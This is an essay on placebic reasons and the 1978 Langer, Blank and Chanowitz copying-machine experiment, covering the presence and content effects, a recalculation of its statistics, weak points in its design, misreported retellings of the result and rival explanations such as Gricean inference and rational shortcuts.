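# Placebic reasons: whether the content of a justification matters for compliance

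## What a placebic reason is

A placebic reason is a clause that has the form of a reason but adds no information the listener lacks. The stock example takes place at a library copying machine. A man is about to copy some pages when a stranger walks up, says how many pages she has, and asks to go first. She can ask in three ways:

- No reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
- An empty reason: the same question, followed by "because I have to make copies".
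- A real reason: the same question, followed by "because I'm in a rush".

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tried these requests on people at a City University of New York copier. They called the clause about making copies "placebic" information. When the favour was small, people agreed about as often with this clause as with the real reason.

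People ask to use a copying machine only to make copies, so the man learns nothing from "because I have to make copies". Langer and colleagues describe this clause as redundant in the information-theory sense, meaning that it does not reduce the listener's uncertainty. If he decides only on what he has learned, he should respond to the request the same way with or without the clause. "I'm in a rush" is not much of a reason either, but it is new to him and bears on whether he should give way. A real reason only has to give the listener new information that bears on whether to agree, which the 1978 paper also calls "sufficient information".

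### The analogy with a placebo

The word "placebo" was dismissive early on. Berg (1977), in *Placebos*, quotes an 1811 medical dictionary that applied it to medication "adopted more to please than benefit the patient". The modern interest comes largely from drug trials, where, as *Explanatory mechanisms for placebo effects* notes, patients on inert pills commonly get well just as patients on the drug do. An empty reason is like an inert pill. It looks like a real reason and may have the same effect, but it lacks the content that is supposed to produce that effect.

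The comparison also shows how to measure the effect. Some patients recover without treatment, so a researcher measuring the effect of an inert pill needs a group that takes nothing. Subtracting that group's recovery rate from the placebo group's gives the effect of the inert pill, and subtracting the placebo group's rate from the drug group's gives the effect of the drug's chemistry. The three requests at the copier allow the same two subtractions.

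The medical definition of a placebo raises a puzzle that also applies to placebic reasons. The psychiatrist Arthur Shapiro defined a placebo as something "without specific activity for the condition being treated", and the placebo effect as the therapeutic effect that a placebo produces. *Deconstructing the Placebo Effect and Finding the Meaning Response* combines the two definitions, which makes the placebo effect a therapeutic effect produced by things that have no specific activity. Likewise, an empty reason contains no information, so if more people step aside after hearing one, the cause must be something else about the request, such as the word "because", the politeness of offering any reason, or the listener's guess at what the speaker meant.

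The analogy with medical placebos fails in one respect, because the man at the copier can tell from the sentence he has just heard that the reason is empty. In Brody's account in *Persons and Placebos* (1977), the patient improves while believing that he has taken an active drug, and he cannot discover otherwise by looking at the pill.

### Compliance and the two differences

Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not one accepts the reason given. Langer and colleagues recorded only whether each person let the experimenter use the machine, so someone who thought the reason was silly but stepped aside to avoid a scene counted as having complied.

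Two differences between compliance rates do most of the work in what follows from the experiment:

Presence effect = compliance with a placebic reason − compliance with no reason

Content effect = compliance with a real reason − compliance with a placebic reason

They add up to the whole advantage of a real reason over no reason. Either can be zero while the other is large, as two imaginary libraries show.

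| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library A | 50% | 80% | 80% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Library B | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0 points | 30 points |

In Library A, people let someone use the machine if the request includes anything that sounds like a reason, while in Library B people respond only to what the reason tells them. A researcher who tested only the bare request and the real reason would find 50% and 80% compliance in both libraries, and so couldn't tell them apart. An empty reason may also lower compliance below that of the bare request if it irritates people.

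### Weak, false, pretextual and irrelevant reasons

People use "empty" loosely for several kinds of bad reason, and most of them are not placebic.

Suppose the stranger says "because I'd like to get back before my tea goes cold". That reason is weak but not placebic, because it tells the man something new that has some bearing on her request. The difference matters when interpreting experiments. If people turn down requests with weak reasons more often than requests with strong ones, they must be taking in the content.

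The placebic reason given at the copier, that she has to make copies, is true but adds no information to her request. A false reason, such as "because my train leaves in ten minutes" from someone with no train to catch, adds misleading information.

A pretext can also be true. Suppose she tells him "because I teach at noon". She does teach at noon, but she would have asked anyway because she hates queues. Her stated reason is new to him, relevant and accurate, but it isn't her motive.

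The closest thing to a placebic reason is an irrelevant one, such as "because my sister plays the cello". This is new to the listener, so it isn't placebic, and it has no bearing on the copier, so it isn't a real reason either. Langer and colleagues similarly distinguish information people ignore because it is irrelevant from information they ignore because they already know it. The need to make copies is relevant because it is the purpose of the request, but the listener knew it before she asked.

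Placebic reasons also differ from pseudo-profound statements, which are strings of buzzwords with correct syntax but no discernible meaning, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In the first study in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015), students gave such statements an average rating of 2.6 on a five-point scale of profundity. The statements make no request, so the ratings measure judgments of meaning rather than compliance. A placebic reason accompanies a request and has a plain meaning that the listener already knows.

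### Hard cases

The definition gives clean results at the copier. Everyday phrases are messier.

A librarian might ask a visitor to leave her bag at the desk "because it is the rule". A first-time visitor learns that the demand is not the librarian's whim and that other visitors face it too, which is a real reason, and for many people a sufficient one. A visitor who comes every day learns nothing from it, and neither does one who knows the rule and has just asked what it is for, since "it is the rule" only repeats what she wants explained.

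Whether "for security reasons" is placebic depends on what else the listener might have supposed. If a hotel closes its roof terrace "for security reasons", a guest can rule out bad weather and repairs. He has learned a little, though he can't check the reason and it would be a convenient pretext. At an airport checkpoint, he could already assume that every instruction has to do with security, so the phrase rules nothing out and is placebic.

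"Because I said so" is the hardest of the three. Taken literally, it tells the child nothing new, since the child has just heard the parent say it. But the parent is also claiming a right to obedience without further argument and announcing that the discussion is over. A child who had taken the parent's earlier remark for a suggestion now knows it was an order. The definition holds up only if one separates what the clause states from what a listener can infer from the fact that somebody said it. "Because I said so" is placebic in its stated content, even though the child may infer something new from it. The man at the copier might similarly infer that nobody would offer an excuse without some need, and anyone who explains a presence effect has to address that possibility.

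In all of these cases, whether the same words are an empty reason depends on what the listener already knows. Inertness in Shapiro's definition is similarly relative to "the condition being treated" (an antibiotic does nothing specific for a viral cold). Even the copier clause, "I have to make copies," can be informative if the machine also scans and sends faxes, because it rules out those two jobs. But "I'm in a rush" is empty to someone who has just watched the stranger sprint across the reading room.

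Experimenters have to write one clause for many listeners, so a clause meant to be empty may still inform some of them. If people comply 50% of the time when they learn nothing new and 90% of the time when they learn something useful, and the clause is news to a quarter of them, compliance with the clause is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 90% = 60%. The experimenter would see a presence effect of 10 points even though nobody responded to the mere form of a reason.

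### Why it matters to theories of voluntary compliance

The question matters because explanations are important in accounts of why people obey. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe two models. In the deterrence model, authorities get compliance by threatening punishment, which works only as long as they keep watching. In the self-regulatory model, people comply because they regard the authority as legitimate and feel they ought to. They come to see it as legitimate largely by judging that it decides fairly and treats them with respect, and they look for "honest explanations" of what it decided and why. According to Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, explanations play a similar part at work. Employees often know little about how their managers reach decisions, so they may have only their managers'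 explanations to go on when judging whether a decision was fair.

The chain therefore runs from explanation to a judgment of fairness, and from there to cooperation. Cooperation does not necessarily show that people found the decision fair. If people in some setting behave as in Library A, an official who gives an empty explanation gets the same compliance as one who gives a real one, so compliance there is no evidence that anyone weighed the decision and found it fair. Tyler (2007), in *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, comes close to inferring a judgment of fairness from cooperation when he notes that people keep to fair decisions over time and takes this to suggest that their acceptance is genuine, and not simply the result of fear or coercion. But compliance can have causes other than fear, coercion or genuine acceptance, such as the mere presence of an explanation.

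MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, raises the broader worry that authorities can use the appearance of fair procedure as an easy way to win people over and distract them from unfair outcomes. He reports a case that a collaborator saw at a settlement conference. The lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might hold out for a proper hearing. So the judge put on a robe, summoned the plaintiff to an otherwise empty courtroom and had her take the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. The session had the form of a hearing, but the lawyers had agreed on the terms before she spoke. This is a single secondhand anecdote with no comparison case, so we don't know whether she would have settled without the hearing.

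Her case also shows that an empty explanation could produce compliance in two ways. The person could comply without judging fairness at all, or could judge the decision fair based on appearances. MacCoun cites a study of litigants in non-binding arbitration in nine American states, in which the decision to accept an award was more strongly associated with ratings of the procedure's fairness (a standardized coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). That makes it harder to believe that fairness judgments have no effect on compliance. It doesn't rule out the second possibility, because the woman in the witness chair might have given her hearing a high rating too.

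Researchers who study workplace explanations doubted early on that any explanation will do, and they have evidence against the idea. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that managers' accounts helped only when employees found them adequate and sincere. In one experiment they describe, by Skarlicki, Folger and Gee, people who got a bad outcome with a polite message or an apology but no substance saw more unfairness and manipulation than people who got no message. This resembles a negative presence effect, in the terms used for the copier study, though on ratings of fairness and not on compliance. These people had also just lost something, so they had more reason to examine the wording than someone giving up a minute at a copier.

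The larger body of evidence on explanations is of limited help in separating the presence effect from the content effect. *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of 54 samples by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, treats giving an explanation and the adequacy of the explanation as separate variables, and finds that explanations strongly affect judgments of justice and responses such as cooperation and retaliation. The two explanation variables correspond only loosely to the presence and content effects. Much of the experimental work in this field, as Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe it, compares an excuse or a justification with no explanation. An excuse normally has content, so that comparison measures the sum of the two effects, the same 30 points that Library A and Library B have in common. To separate the effects, an experimenter has to add a group of people who hear an explanation without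 content.

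## The 1978 copying-machine experiment

Langer and colleagues added that group to a field experiment at the library copier of the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. They were questioning the assumption, made by most theories in social psychology, that people attend to what others tell them and act on what they learn. They doubted that people do this very often outside a laboratory.

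They proposed that someone who hears a familiar kind of request follows a script, a learned sequence of expected moves. They wrote the script for favours as "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". A person following it notices that a reason was given and agrees without weighing it. Langer called this mindlessness, which means acting on the familiar structure of a situation while ignoring relevant content. She and Robert Abelson had already found something similar in 1972, when changing only the order of the words in a request changed compliance.

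### Procedure

The subjects were 120 adults, 68 men and 52 women, who came to use the copier. An experimenter sat at a table with a view of the machine and waited for someone to put material on it. Just before the person paid, the experimenter walked over and said "Excuse me, I have 5 pages" or "Excuse me, I have 20 pages". The experimenter then asked "May I use the xerox machine?" and gave no reason, the placebic reason ("because I have to make copies") or the real one ("because I'm in a rush"), chosen at random.

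The experimenters approached nobody when there was a line at the machine, and they waited at least five minutes between subjects.

Langer and colleagues counted a favour as small if the subject had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as big if the subject had fewer. For a subject with 12 pages, letting an experimenter with 5 pages go first was a small favour, and letting one with 20 go first was a big one. To learn how many pages the subject had, the experimenter returned to the table after getting an answer and counted the copies the subject made.

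Langer and colleagues predicted that people asked for a small favour would follow the script, so the placebic reason would get as much compliance as the real one, and both would get more than the bare request. If people weighed the information instead, only the real reason could get more compliance than the bare request. The researchers expected people asked for a big favour to have enough at stake to start listening, so the placebic reason would work no better than no reason.

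### Results

| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | .60 (9 of 15) | .93 (14 of 15) | .94 (15 of 16) |
| Big favour | .24 (6 of 25) | .24 (6 of 25) | .42 (10 of 24) |

The paper gives the proportions and the group sizes. The counts can be calculated from these because, in each group, only one whole number of people rounds to the printed proportion.

For small favours, the presence effect was 33 points and the content effect was less than 1 point. For big favours, the presence effect was zero and the content effect was 18 points. The results therefore resembled Library A for small favours and Library B for big ones. The size of the favour mattered more than any wording. Of the 46 people asked for a small favour, 38 (83%) agreed, compared with 22 of the 74 (30%) asked for a big one.

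Langer and colleagues concluded that two strangers can get through an exchange like this "rather automatically", but that when agreeing takes some effort, people start to think about the request and the content of the reason begins to matter.

### The letters and the memos

The same paper also reports two experiments with written requests, but retellings usually leave these experiments out. In the first, Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless five-item questionnaire to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. One question was whether forests or playgrounds are more enjoyable public places to spend time. The cover letter had no letterhead. It was worded as either a request or a demand for a reply, and it either ended with thanks and the name George L. Lewis or had no signature.

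Langer and colleagues assumed that signed requests and unsigned demands look like the letters people usually get, while unsigned requests and signed demands do not. They expected this difference to matter to physicians, who had more experience with correspondence, but not to the people from the directory.

| | Familiar form | Unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 55% (11 of 20) | 32% (6 of 19) |
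| Directory | 20% (4 of 20) | 37% (7 of 19) |

As predicted, the physicians returned more of the familiar letters, but the people from the directory returned more of the supposedly unfamiliar ones. Langer and colleagues suggested that many of the people from the directory were office workers, who are used to signed demands and unsigned requests from their managers. That may be so, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The physicians' result also came mostly from one of the two familiar letters, the signed request, which 7 of 10 answered. Only 4 of 10 answered the unsigned demand, a rate only slightly higher than the 6 of 19 who answered an unfamiliar letter.

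For the second written experiment, Langer and colleagues first collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the Graduate Center to learn what a familiar memo looked like. Of these, 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries one of four versions of a memo whose only message was to return it to Room 238. The building had no Room 238, so the mailroom attendants set the returned memos aside. Nine of the 10 secretaries who got an unsigned request returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 (60%) who got one of the other versions.

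Neither experiment tests placebic reasons. No letter or memo gave a reason, so neither a presence effect nor a content effect can be measured. The experiments varied the structure of the request: whether it asked or ordered, and whether it had a name at the bottom. The results bear on Langer's wider claim that a familiar form is enough to get a response, but the memo experiment assumes that a secretary who thought about the sheet would have thrown it away. Returning it takes a few seconds, and a secretary might sensibly suppose that somebody wanted it back.

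### Reworking the statistics

The well-known claim is that an empty reason beats no reason when the favour is small. The evidence for it comes from 30 people, 9 of 15 who agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 who agreed with the placebic one. Langer and colleagues did not report a test of those two groups alone. (The tests and p-values that follow are recalculations from the published figures and do not appear in the paper, except where it is named as their source.)

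Fisher's exact test suits groups this small. Seven of the 30 people refused, six of them in the no-reason group. If the wording made no difference, the seven refusals would fall at random among the 30 people. The test counts how many of the possible arrangements put at least six of them in the no-reason group:

P = [C(15,6) × C(15,1) + C(15,7) × C(15,0)] / C(30,7) = (75,075 + 6,435) / 2,035,800 = .040

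Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. An equally lopsided result in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is .08, above the usual threshold of .05. If one fewer person had agreed to the bare request (8 of 15), the p-value would have been about .035, below the threshold. With one more (10 of 15), it would have been about .17.

Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, and other methods give the claim more support. The paper used an analysis of variance, scoring each person 1 for agreeing and 0 for refusing. Applying that method to these two groups alone gives F(1,114) = 4.65 and a p-value of about .03. So there is some evidence for a presence effect, but whether it is significant at the .05 level depends on the test.

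Langer and colleagues reported a stronger result for small favours, F(1,114) = 6.35, from a contrast that pools the placebic and real groups (29 of 31 agreed) and compares them with the people who heard no reason (9 of 15). These counts reproduce the printed value exactly, which confirms that this was the comparison. The researchers chose the contrast in advance because they predicted that the two kinds of reason would work equally well. But people who hear a real reason may agree because of its content, and this contrast counts their agreement as evidence for the placebic reason too.

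If 13 people had agreed to the placebic request instead of 14, the pooled contrast would still be significant by the paper's method (F = 4.99, p about .03), but the difference between the placebic and no-reason groups would not be (F = 2.86, p about .09).

| Comparison | Counts | Fisher's exact test, two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Small favour: placebic against none | 14 of 15, 9 of 15 | .08 |
| Small favour: real against none | 15 of 16, 9 of 15 | .04 |
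| Small favour: both reasons against none | 29 of 31, 9 of 15 | .01 |
| Big favour: real against placebic | 10 of 24, 6 of 25 | .23 |

The evidence that content mattered for big favours is weaker still. For these, the paper's contrast pools the groups the other way, comparing the real-reason group with the placebic and no-reason groups combined. Even so, the result is only F(1,114) = 2.83, with a reported p-value between .05 and .10. The 18-point gap between the real-reason and placebic groups alone is well within what chance could produce.

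The paper also gives p < .05 for the overall effect of wording across both sizes of favour, with F(2,108) = 3.02. When F has two degrees of freedom in the numerator, its p-value has a simple formula:

p = (1 + 2F/108)^(−54) = (1 + 6.04/108)^(−54) = .053

The result needed an F of 3.08 to reach .05. The paper makes a similar error for the effect of the experimenter, giving p < .01 for F(1,108) = 6.67 when the correct value is about .011. These errors are tiny, and a p-value of .053 is about as much evidence as .049. They matter only because the paper reports each result as passing a threshold it narrowly missed.

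The paper's theory needs more than a presence effect for small favours. It needs the presence effect to shrink when the favour is big, and Langer and colleagues did not report a test of whether it did. The estimate is easy to work out:

(.93 − .60) − (.24 − .24) = .33

Its standard error, calculated from the four cells involved, is .19, which gives a rough 95% interval of −.03 to .70. The data are therefore compatible both with a presence effect that is the same for the two kinds of favour and with one that is much larger for one kind than the other.

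In Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman added the two rows together, ignoring the size of the favour. Compliance for the three wordings was then 37.5%, 50% and 62.5%, with 40 people in each group (he prints the last figure as .628 because he worked from rounded proportions). On these totals, the presence effect and the content effect are both 12.5 points, each with a standard error of about 11. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that an empty reason helps a little and a good reason helps twice as much, if either does anything. The totals depend on the mix of big and small favours at this copier, so they are no better a guide to other settings than the separate rows are. But they do show how much the famous result depends on the 46 of the 120 people who were asked for a small favour.

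The written experiments have similar problems. For the memos, the paper compares 9 of 10 with 18 of 30 and reports t(38) = 1.78, p < .05. That result requires a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and gives p = .04. The two-tailed p is .08, and Fisher's exact test gives .12. For the physicians' letters, the paper compares the 11 of 20 with everyone else and reports an F of 5.91, but the printed return rates give an F of about 4.4, which is still significant (p about .04).

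The placebic reason may still have had an effect. The jump from 60% to 93% is large, and Langer and colleagues predicted it. But with 15 people in a group, only a large difference could have come near significance, so a significant result from a study this size tends to overstate the true effect. The nearly identical rates of 93% and 94% also don't show that content was irrelevant. Showing that would take a much larger sample and an equivalence test, which checks whether two rates differ by less than a margin stated in advance.

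### Weak points in the design

A woman who did not know the hypotheses ran half the sessions, and a man who did know them ran the other half. His tone or timing could have helped the wording he expected to succeed. Langer and colleagues found that the woman got more compliance overall and that the experimenter made no difference to the pattern. This is only mildly reassuring, because if the sessions were divided evenly, each experimenter approached seven or eight people in each small-favour group, enough to reveal only a very large difference between them. The comparison also can't separate the effect of knowing the hypotheses from the effect of the experimenter's sex.

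The size of the favour raises a harder problem, because it depended partly on how many pages the subject had to copy. The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages, and the favour counted as big if the subject had fewer. Someone with 3 pages could therefore only be asked for a big favour, and someone with 30 pages only for a small one. The experimenter's choice of 5 or 20 pages determined the size of the favour only for people with jobs in between. As a result, the small-favour row contains more people with long copying jobs, and the big-favour row more people with short ones.

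Language Log points out that the copier's users were presumably a mixture of students, faculty and office staff, who may have differed in how much they had to copy and how much time they had. Someone copying a whole report for an employer may mind a delay less than a student with two pages to copy before class. If the placebic reason worked in one row and failed in the other, the difference may therefore reflect who was asked rather than the size of the favour. Comparisons within a row are safer because people were randomly assigned to the different wordings.

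Counting the subject's pages after the answer also carries a small risk. A subject who agreed and waited might have run out of time and copied fewer pages than planned, so a small favour could have been recorded as a big one. The paper doesn't report whether the experimenters checked for this, or how they classified a subject with the same number of pages as the experimenter.

The requests differ in more than the information they give. The bare request is shorter than the others, as Liberman notes, and a longer request may sound more polite or give the listener more time to step back. Lumley (2024), in *Say the magic word?*, points out that both versions with a reason contained the word "because" and the version without a reason did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the reason. Langer and colleagues never tested a request like "I'm in a rush.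 May I use the xerox machine?", which would have separated them by giving the reason without the word.

The 1978 experiment also used only one placebic sentence and one real one. Liberman suggests, not quite seriously, that "because I have to make copies" was so self-absorbed that people gave way out of pity or to avoid arguing. A different empty reason might have produced more or less compliance. Valerie Folkes varied the reasons in her own copier experiments in 1985 and did not reproduce the 1978 result.

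### How others retold the result

One of the most prominent retellings of the experiment is in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003), a revised version of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's lecture for the 2002 Nobel prize in economics. He used the copier study to illustrate how loosely people monitor their own thinking. He wrote that people "rejected" unqualified requests but that "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation was accepted", and he did not mention the size of the favour.

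Liberman's totals were a reply to this passage. His main complaint was that Kahneman had turned a difference between two groups' rates of compliance into a rule about what people do. People granted 37.5% of the bare requests, which Kahneman had described as rejected, including 60% of those for a small favour. They refused half of the placebic requests, which he had described as accepted, including 76% of those for a big favour. "Almost any statement" is also too broad a description of an experiment that tested only two explanations.

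In the comments under the post, a reader defended Kahneman by arguing that a review article has to leave out details, and that only the small-favour results were relevant because Kahneman was discussing moments when people pay little attention. That is a fair reason to leave out the big favours, but the word "rejected" is still wrong, because most people granted the small favour even when they were given no reason.

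The experimenters avoided lines, but Kahneman also wrote that the experimenter "tried to cut in line", and Robert Cialdini wrote in *Influence*, in an extract on Bookmate, that the request went to people "waiting in line". Asking to go ahead of a queue is a different request from asking one person to wait a few minutes, because other people are watching and also lose time.

Cialdini mentions that the favour was small, but he quotes the request as one for five pages and reports that 94% agreed to it. *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, a 2018 paper on a trial of text-message reminders, also gives the rates of 60%, 93% and 94% for the five-page request. Those are the rates for all small favours, which included requests to copy 20 pages made to people who had more than 20 of their own. A five-page request to someone with three pages counted as a big favour.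 Langer and colleagues did not publish separate rates for 5 and 20 pages, so readers cannot tell from their paper what share of people agreed to the five-page request.

The same 2018 paper criticizes a stronger claim, by Cialdini, Goldstein and Martin, about the "unique motivational influence" of the word "because". That claim is central to the account of the study given by Jonah Berger, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. In *Magic words* (2023), an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, he described the three requests and said that "the word because led about a 50% increase in compliance". He did not mention big and small favours. Berger goes further in *Magic Words*, a written summary of his book of that name, saying that adding one word to a sentence can make others about 50 percent more likely to agree to a request.

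The placebic version of the request added six words and the real version five, so nobody heard a request with only one word added. The 50% figure does match the combined results for small and big favours: 45 of the 80 people who heard either reason agreed (56%), exactly one and a half times the 37.5% who agreed without a reason. But half of those 80 people heard a real reason. The placebic reason alone raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, an increase of one third. It raised agreement from 60% to 93% for small favours, an increase of just over half, but did not raise it for big ones. Berger's listeners had no way of knowing that the benefit of an empty reason depended on the size of the favour.

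Writers can include the limit briefly. Lumley gives both rows of results in a few lines of dialogue. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a paper on explanations from AI systems, says in one sentence that people accepted less informative excuses for smaller inconveniences. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports all six rates and adds that two identical percentages in a sample don't prove that an effect is zero everywhere.

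In April 2018 the Colorado Division of Probation Services also misreported the paper, in a one-page research bulletin for its probation officers. The bulletin describes the 120 adults as students and gives no compliance rates. It mentions requests for five or twenty copies, but not that the size of the favour changed the result. It also reverses the logic of the experiment. Langer and colleagues expected people who were thinking to respond in the same way to the bare request and to the request with the empty reason, and took the difference they found as a sign that people were not thinking. According to the bulletin, the researchers expected thinking people to respond differently to the two requests.

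The bulletin concludes from this that people are more likely to do something when they get a reason, even one that is illogical or unrelated to the request. The placebic reason at the copier was both logical and related to the request, and its only fault was that the listener already knew it. The bulletin warns that people on probation may differ from library users, and that nobody knows how the results would apply to requests from someone in authority. Its practical advice is mostly harmless, such as asking whether a probationer has done something before and adjusting the request accordingly. But its example of a request, scheduling an intake appointment for treatment, asks far more of a person than a few minutes' wait at a copier. Even at the copier, the empty reason did not increase compliance when the favour was big.

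## Whether people were thinking: rival explanations and the 1985 replications

Langer and colleagues ran the copier experiment to test whether people attend to what others tell them. When an empty reason made people more likely to grant a small favour, the researchers took this as a sign that those people were not paying attention. But people who heard every word might also have agreed more often after an empty reason. In 1985 the psychologist Valerie Folkes published four studies that she took as evidence that people do think about such requests.

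### What the 1978 paper meant by mindlessness

Everyone accepts that people walk and type without much thought. Langer and colleagues applied the word "mindless" to behaviour that looks thoughtful, such as answering a stranger's request. On their account, the person takes in no new information and repeats a response from earlier occasions, when similar information was new.

Langer and colleagues took the term "script" from Robert Abelson, who defined it as "a coherent sequence of events expected by the individual". People can follow a script in this sense and still think. For example, a diner who knows that ordering comes after reading the menu may still study the menu closely. Langer and colleagues used the word more narrowly. In a note at the end of their paper, they say that "script" there implies relatively little mental activity, and they ask readers to take it to mean "mindlessness".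 With that substitution, the claim that people acted mindlessly because they followed a script adds almost no information, much like a placebic reason. The rule "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply" explains the results better because it predicts who will agree.

The rule doesn't cover people who hear no reason. For them the paper has a more general hypothesis, that people start thinking when a message has an unfamiliar structure or when responding takes effort. If a request without a reason breaks the familiar pattern, these people were thinking, and 60% of them still agreed to a small favour.

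The effort hypothesis implies, awkwardly, that the listener takes in the number of pages but ignores the reason, even though he hears both within a few seconds. He needs the number because he can tell that a favour is big only by comparing the stranger's 5 or 20 pages with his own pile. Langer and colleagues accept that people must process something, or nothing would set off the script. They describe it as a minimal amount of structural information, but "twenty pages" is part of the content of the request. A glance at the stranger's papers might be enough to judge the favour, but the listener would still have to get its size right and then miss an empty clause a moment later.

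Langer later described mindlessness differently, in *Matters of mind* (1992), as an over-reliance on old categories that leaves a person oblivious to new aspects of the situation. It is less clear that agreeing to the placebic request is mindless in this sense, since the clause contains nothing new for the person to miss. Her term for the opposite state, mindfulness, is also easy to confuse with the state people seek in meditation. According to *Psychology's own mindfulness* (2019), a history of her work, most research on mindfulness differs from hers in its origins, definitions and goals.

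### The argument for mindlessness

The paper's reasoning about small favours has four steps:

1. The clause "because I have to make copies" gives the listener no information.
2. People who process the content of a request will therefore respond to the request with this clause as they would to the bare request.
3. People asked for a small favour did not respond to the two requests in the same way.
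4. So those people did not process the content.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three are open to doubt.

The evidence for a difference in responses is thin. Even if the difference is real, most people who agreed to the placebic request would probably have agreed anyway, since 60% agreed to the bare request. On the simplest reading, the clause changed the answer of about one listener in three. The rest answered as they would have without it, which thoughtful people could also have done, so the argument covers only about a third of the people who heard the clause.

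Langer and colleagues were more cautious about their conclusion than many people who cite them. They conceded that their studies may show only that "subjects are not thinking about what one thinks they are thinking about". The man at the copier could have been working out a footnote or wondering whether he had enough coins. To test this, a researcher would need to know everything a person in his position might be thinking about. Because the possibilities are endless, they left the stronger claim, that people's minds were relatively blank, as a conjecture.

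Without the stronger claim, the conclusion is only that some people failed to use one relevant detail, which is a much smaller finding than the word "mindless" suggests. A chess player who lends a spectator a pen without listening to why he wants it may be thinking very hard about her game.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave a reason to distrust the answers people would give if experimenters asked what they had been thinking. They reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes and are sometimes unaware that something influenced their response. A man who says he stepped aside because the stranger needed copies may be working out a plausible cause after the fact, as an observer would. The dispute over whether people can report their thinking was close enough to the dispute over whether they were thinking that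 a 1986 review in the *Western Journal of Speech Communication* took up both.

A memory test would avoid part of this problem. The experimenter could ask each person, a minute later, what reason the stranger gave. Anyone who couldn't say probably never took it in. A correct answer would show that the person had heard the reason, though not that they had used it in deciding. The 1978 experimenters gave no such test, so we can't tell from their data which people missed the reason and which heard it and didn't care.

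### What an empty clause can tell a listener

The placebic clause states no new information, but a listener may still infer something from hearing someone say it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to be helpful, so when a remark seems pointless, they look for a meaning that would give it a point. The listener at the copier might suppose that the stranger has some need she hasn't spelled out, or that she knows she is imposing and is trying to be polite.

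Such inferences can produce the whole 1978 pattern in someone who attends to every word. Imagine 200 strangers who ask to go first, half of whom have a pressing need, and suppose they choose their words as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Bare request | Placebic reason | "I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strangers with a pressing need | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 strangers without one | 80 | 10 | 10 |
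| Chance that the speaker has a pressing need | 20% | 67% | 86% |

Each figure in the last row is the number of needy speakers who used those words divided by the total number of speakers who used them. For the placebic reason, that is 20 out of 30.

Now suppose a listener grants a small favour when the chance of a pressing need is above 50%, and a big one when it is above 75%. He refuses the bare request for either favour, grants the placebic request only if the favour is small, and grants either favour to someone in a rush. This listener shows a presence effect and no content effect for small favours, and the reverse for big ones. Langer and colleagues took the same pattern as evidence that people think only when the favour is big. Thresholds would vary among real people, so compliance rates would fall between 0 and 100%.

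The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that strangers with a pressing need use the empty clause twice as often as others do. Someone with an urgent need would normally name it, so a careful listener might take the empty clause as a sign that nothing is urgent and become less willing to help. An experimenter could test whether the clause suggests need by having people hear one of the three requests and rate how badly the speaker needs the machine. If the bare and placebic requests received the same ratings, inference about need could not explain the presence effect, although inference about politeness still might.

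### Other reasons to agree

A listener could also notice that the clause is empty, infer nothing from it, and still agree more readily than he would to the bare request. In that case, people who process content would respond differently to the two requests.

The person at the copier might be taking a sensible shortcut. Suppose he wants to help only people who have a good reason. Waiting for five pages takes 60 seconds, but refusing is awkward, and he would wait 50 seconds to avoid it. Turning away someone with a bad reason then saves him only 10 seconds. If one reason in ten is bad, checking every reason saves him an average of one second per request, which is so little that it makes sense to agree whenever he hears a reason. With twenty pages, the wait is 240 seconds and turning away a bad reason saves 190, so checking saves an average of 19 seconds per request, and he starts to listen to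 the reasons people give.

The small size of the favour cannot explain the presence effect by itself, because a request for five pages without a reason is just as easy to grant. The shortcut also depends on most reasons being good, so that the presence of a reason is a fair guide to its quality. This explanation and the script theory make the same predictions for the copier, and under both the listener didn't examine the clause. They differ on whether he was being sensible. A person using a shortcut should drop it when it stops working, for instance after a librarian warns that strangers have been jumping the queue with silly excuses. Someone acting from habit would be slower to change.

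Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found a similar division in persuasion. Her subjects read a message from a likable or an unlikable person, who gave either two or six arguments. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, regardless of the person's likability. Those who expected to discuss something else relied on likability instead, a rule of thumb that often works well enough when little is at stake. The result makes it plausible that people at the copier used a shortcut, but it doesn't show that they did, because Chaiken measured opinions rather than compliance, and six arguments differ from two in number as well as content.

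Two other explanations, both from Mark Liberman of Language Log, assume less about what people were thinking. One is that only the length of the request matters. If so, the placebic reason should work at least as well as the real one, since it is a word longer, and it should also help with big favours. It didn't help with big favours at the copier, but the 95% confidence interval around that zero difference runs from about −24 to +24 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of length.

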